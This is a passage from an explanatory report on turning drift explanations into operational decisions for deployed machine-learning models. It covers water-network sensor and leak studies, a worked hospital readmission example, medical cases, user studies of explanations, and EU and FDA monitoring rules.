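Once an explanation has passed its checks, someone still has to decide what to do. Hinder and colleagues list three responses to drift: adapt the model, redo an analysis, or have a person step in. Operators often know too little to choose between them. According to the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), an alarm helps little if engineers cannot tell what changed, why, how serious it is, which component caused it and what to do next. Repeated alarms without such guidance cause *alert fatigue*, and some teams start to ignore their monitors or switch them off. Respondents to a survey of 91 practitioners, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), also reported alert fatigue and asked for recommendations for resolving problems. *Monitoring Machine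 Learning Systems in Production* (2026) still lists linking a detected shift to its effect on the model and the business as an open problem.

An operator also needs a limit on acceptable error, preferably set before the alarm. No explanation of drift can supply this limit, because it depends on the consequences of mistakes.

### Matching the action to the finding

| Action | Finding that supports it | Evidence still missing |
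|---|---|---|
| Repair a sensor or data pipeline | One feature changed while closely related features did not | An inspection that confirms the fault |
| Keep the model | The drift affects only features or cases that don't raise its error | Recent outcomes, in case they have drifted too |
| Restrict the model | The errors are concentrated in a group that staff can recognise | The error on the remaining cases, and how well staff handle the others |
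| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases correctly, but its probabilities are too high or too low | Recent outcomes for both low-risk and high-risk cases |
| Retrain | A model trained on recent data does better on held-out recent cases | Its performance in groups that the old model handled well |
| Roll back | The new version does worse than the old one on the same recent cases | Whether the old version is still good enough |
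| Withdraw | The error is above the limit and no smaller step brings it down | How well people or a simpler method would do instead |

An operator should look for a fault before retraining. If a sensor has failed, retraining fits the model to false readings, and the correct readings will cause drift again when a technician replaces the sensor. A causal explanation can suggest where to look, but someone usually has to confirm the fault by other means. The hospital's extra emergencies could be real, or the admissions software could have started recording transfers as emergencies. Staff could find out by checking a few dozen admissions by hand.

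A model can stay in use if the drift doesn't harm its performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* gives the example of a shift in a feature that is pure random noise. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) proposes a test that looks for changes in the model's error and for the features behind them, which is a better basis for deciding whether to keep the model than the size of the drift.

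Recalibration changes a model's probabilities but keeps its ranking of cases. Suppose the hospital's model predicts that younger patients with planned admissions will not be readmitted, but their real risk has risen from 5 to 15 percent. Recalibration can correct the risk that staff see without changing any yes/no predictions. The correction would matter if the hospital offered a follow-up call to everyone with a risk above 10 percent.

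Retraining is the usual advice after outcome drift. In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, a laboratory study of phishing detection, Fernando and Komninos (2026) call rebuilding the model necessary whenever the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. That is too strong, since retraining on the hospital's two features would change no predictions. They note that there may be too few new cases, so that the new model depends heavily on which ones happened to arrive, and they suggest combining old and new data with different weights. They also grade individual messages by how unusual they are for the class the model assigned. Normal drift needs no action, and a build-up of abnormal cases suggests retraining. Beyond a further threshold, the prediction is probably wrong. An operator could hold back messages in that last range without restricting the model for everyone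 else.

Retraining can also worsen predictions for cases that the old model handled well. Singh and colleagues found this in their study of health insurance coverage in Louisiana, where the model retrained for everyone had a ROC-AUC of 0.42 in one subgroup, compared with 0.66 for the targeted update. They chose this subgroup because the retrained model did badly there, so the comparison favours the targeted update, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The result is still a good reason to compare the old and new models group by group before replacing the old one.

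Rolling back a model undoes an update but not the drift. The old version's good record comes from older cases, so an operator has to test it on recent ones.

### A water network with faulty sensors

Explanations are easiest to act on when each feature corresponds to a device that someone can inspect. Hinder and colleagues simulated water pressure in L-Town, a test network, using realistic demand patterns, and planted faults in two pressure sensors at different times. Pressure also varied with consumers' habits, so a changed reading did not necessarily mean that a sensor was faulty.

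The team's time model was an adaptive random forest, which updates as readings arrive. It predicted Fourier terms of time that repeat every 500 readings. iPFI, the running version of permutation importance, identified both faulty sensors, but with some delay. Tests with other sensors and faults gave similar results.

The paper does not quantify the delay, but the formula for a running average gives a rough estimate. With one reading every 15 minutes and the settings that worked well in iPFI's own tests, the average would take between 17 hours and a week to move halfway to a new value. That may be acceptable for a slowly degrading sensor, but a burst pipe would lose water the whole time.

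*Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations* (Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to leaks. Area A of L-Town, which resembles part of the old town of Limassol in Cyprus, has 764 pipes but only 29 pressure sensors, so most leaks are some distance from the nearest sensor. A sensor fault changes one device's readings, whereas a leak changes the pressure across the network. The team therefore had to show that the most important sensor should be near the leak.

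Their argument treats a leak as extra demand of size $a$ at one junction. Under certain assumptions, the leak changes the long-run reading at a junction $d$ pipes away by less than

$$\frac{C\,a^{\alpha}\,q^{d}}{1-q},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ describe how strongly readings respond to demand and $q$ is below 1. If $q$ is one half, this upper limit halves with every additional pipe. To calculate $q$, take the share of a difference in pressures that survives one time step, and multiply it by one more than the largest number of pipes that meet at any junction. If four pipes meet somewhere, less than a fifth of a difference may survive each step, which is a strong requirement. The result also limits the effect only from above, so it doesn't guarantee that the nearest sensor changes most.

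The simulations were more convincing. Vaquet and colleagues created leaks with diameters from 7 to 19 millimetres in one-month windows, with a reading every 15 minutes. They simulated 230 scenarios for each leak size and pipe. They also simulated sensor faults in the water network and in a 58-node electricity grid in which five nodes were measured. Each method chose the sensor that best distinguished the readings before the change from those after it. The table shows the average number of steps through the network from that sensor to the leak, and the F1 score for finding faulty sensors.

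| Method | Steps from leak | Faulty water sensors | Faulty grid sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.8 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Largest change in average | 7.7 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 8.0 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Random forest, permutation importance | 5.1 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Extremely randomised trees, built-in importance | 5.6 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression, weights | 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
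| Linear support vector machine, weights | 7.1 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The tree-based methods found faulty water sensors almost perfectly. The best of them missed about one fault in a hundred, while comparing averages missed about one in eight. The linear models failed, perhaps because pressures at neighbouring sensors are so strongly correlated that they can spread their weights over several sensors. In the electricity grid, even the best method found only two thirds of the faults. Worse results were expected there, because each grid node serves a single household and its signal is much noisier.

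For leaks, the sensor that the random forest ranked first was on average 19 percent farther away than the closest one. That narrows the search but does not identify the pipe. The lower rankings were also less reliable, since the top three sensors included, on average, fewer than two of the three nearest. Errors were concentrated in certain areas, such as near the point where water enters the network, where the strong inflow hid small leaks.

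These results assume that a detector has already found the exact time of the change. Each leak also lasted until the end of its one-month window, so the method could often use many days of readings from after the change, which a utility would not have on the first day of a leak.

The ranking also does not show whether to send a repair crew or a sensor technician, because a leak and a sensor fault both put one sensor at the top. An operator can compare that sensor with its neighbours. A leak is more likely if their pressures have changed too, and a sensor fault is more likely if they haven't. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) trains a classifier for such events on 204 simulated leaks and 52 simulated sensor faults. Its first test network has only four pressure sensors and one flow sensor. *Challenges, Methods, Data* (2024) warns that researchers often test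 leak detection on very small networks with greatly simplified demand. L-Town is larger and has realistic demand, but it is still a simulation, and none of these experiments shows a utility making a repair because of an explanation.

### The hospital's decision

Suppose the hospital allows an error of at most 10 percent among the patients it uses the model for. The table compares its options for the 1,000 later patients. "Restoring" accuracy means bringing the error for younger planned patients back from 15 to 5 percent.

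| Action | Patients left to the model | Mistakes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Send older emergency patients to staff | 700 | 90 | 12.9% |
| Send younger planned patients to staff | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Restore accuracy for younger planned patients | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Send older emergency patients to staff and restore accuracy for younger planned patients | 700 | 50 | 7.1% |
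| Send both groups to staff | 300 | 30 | 10% |

An operator who read only the input-drift explanation would learn that the number of older emergency patients had tripled. The model was already weakest on this group in the old tests, so sending these patients to staff is a sensible first step. But the operator could then underestimate the remaining error by relying on the old error rates. Those rates give 50 mistakes among 700 patients, or 7.1 percent, which is comfortably below the limit, so the operator would stop there. The real figure is 12.9 percent, because the model now gets 60 younger planned patients wrong instead of 20.

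A quick check might miss the mistake. The operator should expect about 13 errors among 100 of the remaining patients with known outcomes, but a model exactly at the 10 percent error limit would make 13 or more about one time in five. Even if the hospital restored the model's accuracy and measured an error rate of 7.1 percent, it would need about 220 known outcomes to rule out an error rate above 10 percent with 95 percent confidence.

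Automatic diagnosis can lead to the same premature stop. *WATCH* (2025) describes the monitor that Oda tried to tune. The monitor adapts to mild input drift and raises an alarm when it no longer can. A second test runs in parallel and monitors only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the diagnosis is extreme input drift, and if only the main monitor does, it is outcome drift. At the hospital, both kinds of drift happened at once, so both tests could raise an alarm. An operator who followed the rule would then diagnose only input drift and overlook the younger planned patients.

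The table also shows why the error rate alone can mislead. Sending the younger planned patients to staff removes 60 mistakes, but the model's error rate rises from 18 to 20 percent because, even after the outcome drift, it was wrong less often for these patients than for the remaining ones.

Restoring the accuracy is harder, because the hospital has to find out what happened to these patients. If they now go home sooner after an operation, the missing feature may be length of stay. If clerks have started recording planned follow-up visits as readmissions, the hospital should correct the records rather than change the model.

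Until the hospital knows, sending both groups to staff is the only option in the table that meets the limit. It meets the limit exactly, with no margin for chance, and leaves the model with 300 of 1,000 patients. Withdrawing the model for now would probably be simpler. The hospital could keep recording the model's predictions without acting on them, so that it can test a repair as soon as it has one.

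Sending patients to staff also doesn't guarantee better predictions. Suppose the hospital wants an error of at most 10 percent over all 1,000 patients, including those whom staff assess. If the model's accuracy is restored for the younger planned patients, staff can make at most 50 mistakes on the 300 older emergency patients, an error of 17 percent. Without that repair, they can make at most 10, or 3 percent. The model gets 30 percent of this group wrong, so staff would have to do much better than the model in either case, and the hospital should measure their error before relying on them.

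### Cases from medicine

There are few published cases in which a diagnosis of drift changed what operators did. The clearest is from the University of Michigan's hospital, which in April 2020 switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the model had been raising spurious alerts, which they connect with the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital withdrew the model based on what staff knew about their patients, so the case is not evidence for or against explanations from a time model.

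The readmission study by Singh and colleagues is closer to the methods described here. It found a feature that two hospitals had extracted differently. Correcting the extraction repaired the pipeline, whereas retraining might have adapted the model to the inconsistent feature and hidden the fault. The study compares two places rather than two dates, with 7,468 records from one hospital and 6,515 from the other. It used research data, and the paper reports no change in how either hospital treated its patients.

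### Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

*One or two things we know about concept drift* called much of the work on drift explanation "still very basic" in 2024 and said that future methods would need user studies. Very few have followed, and no published experiment appears to have compared operators who dealt with a drift using a model-based explanation with operators who did so without one.

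*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) proposes an approach in which experts describe events that could cause drift, and a statistical comparison finds the event that best fits the data. It also proposes surveys and interviews to learn whether engineers find this helpful and whether it improves business results, but it reports no findings from them. A separate survey of 91 practitioners shows that people want help resolving problems, but it doesn't test whether an explanation of drift provides that help.

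The closest evidence comes from experiments with explanations of single predictions, and it is mixed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) cites studies in which explanations led people to accept too many of a model's answers (*over-reliance*) and others in which people accepted too few.

People may also fail to notice that an explanation is wrong. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants made predictions with help from a model and saw explanations of varying quality. Some of the faulty ones were random and highlighted the image background. Neither accurate nor faulty explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy, their trust in the model or their understanding of it. If the same is true of drift, operators won't catch an explanation based on a bad time model, so the checks have to happen before they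 see it.

Many people don't read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid an attention test inside an explanation, and 87 percent of the participants who saw it failed. They may have had little reason to read closely, because the test appeared in the easiest task, where every participant had already chosen the correct answer and the AI agreed. People who decided within two seconds were right more often than those who took over 20 seconds, 75 percent against 67, probably because the quick decisions were the easy ones. An operator who already suspects that older emergency patients are behind the change might likewise skim an explanation that names them and miss a second paragraph about younger planned patients.

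Showing people a reason to disagree with a model may reduce over-reliance on it. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), participants classified 20 reviews with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Over-reliance was the share of those eight on which a participant agreed with the model. Participants who also saw an explanation for the opposing view agreed with the model less often overall and reported less trust in it, without a significant loss of accuracy. A drift report could similarly place the best case for input drift next to the best case for outcome drift. It is unknown whether this would improve decisions about a deployed model.

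The hospital example could be used as an experiment. One group of operators would get only the alarm, another the input-drift explanation, and a third the full explanation. The researchers would record each person's chosen action and the resulting error, and count stopping at 12.9 percent as a failure. A fourth group would get the misleading explanation based on logistic regression, which points to younger emergency patients. The share of that group who restricted the model for those patients would measure over-reliance.

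### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in medicine, employment and credit. Under Article 72, the provider of such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and to inform the provider and suspend its use if they have reason to believe that it presents a risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so the dates on which these duties apply may have changed.

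None of these provisions requires an explanation of drift. Article 20 comes closest, because a provider that learns of a risk must immediately investigate its causes. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but that explanation covers the system's role in one decision, not a change in the data.

American rules for medical devices are similar. Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and to investigate each event and evaluate its cause. In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices plan how to monitor performance after release. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise specified changes in advance, such as retraining, through a *predetermined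 change control plan*. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, provided that it follows the agreed procedure.
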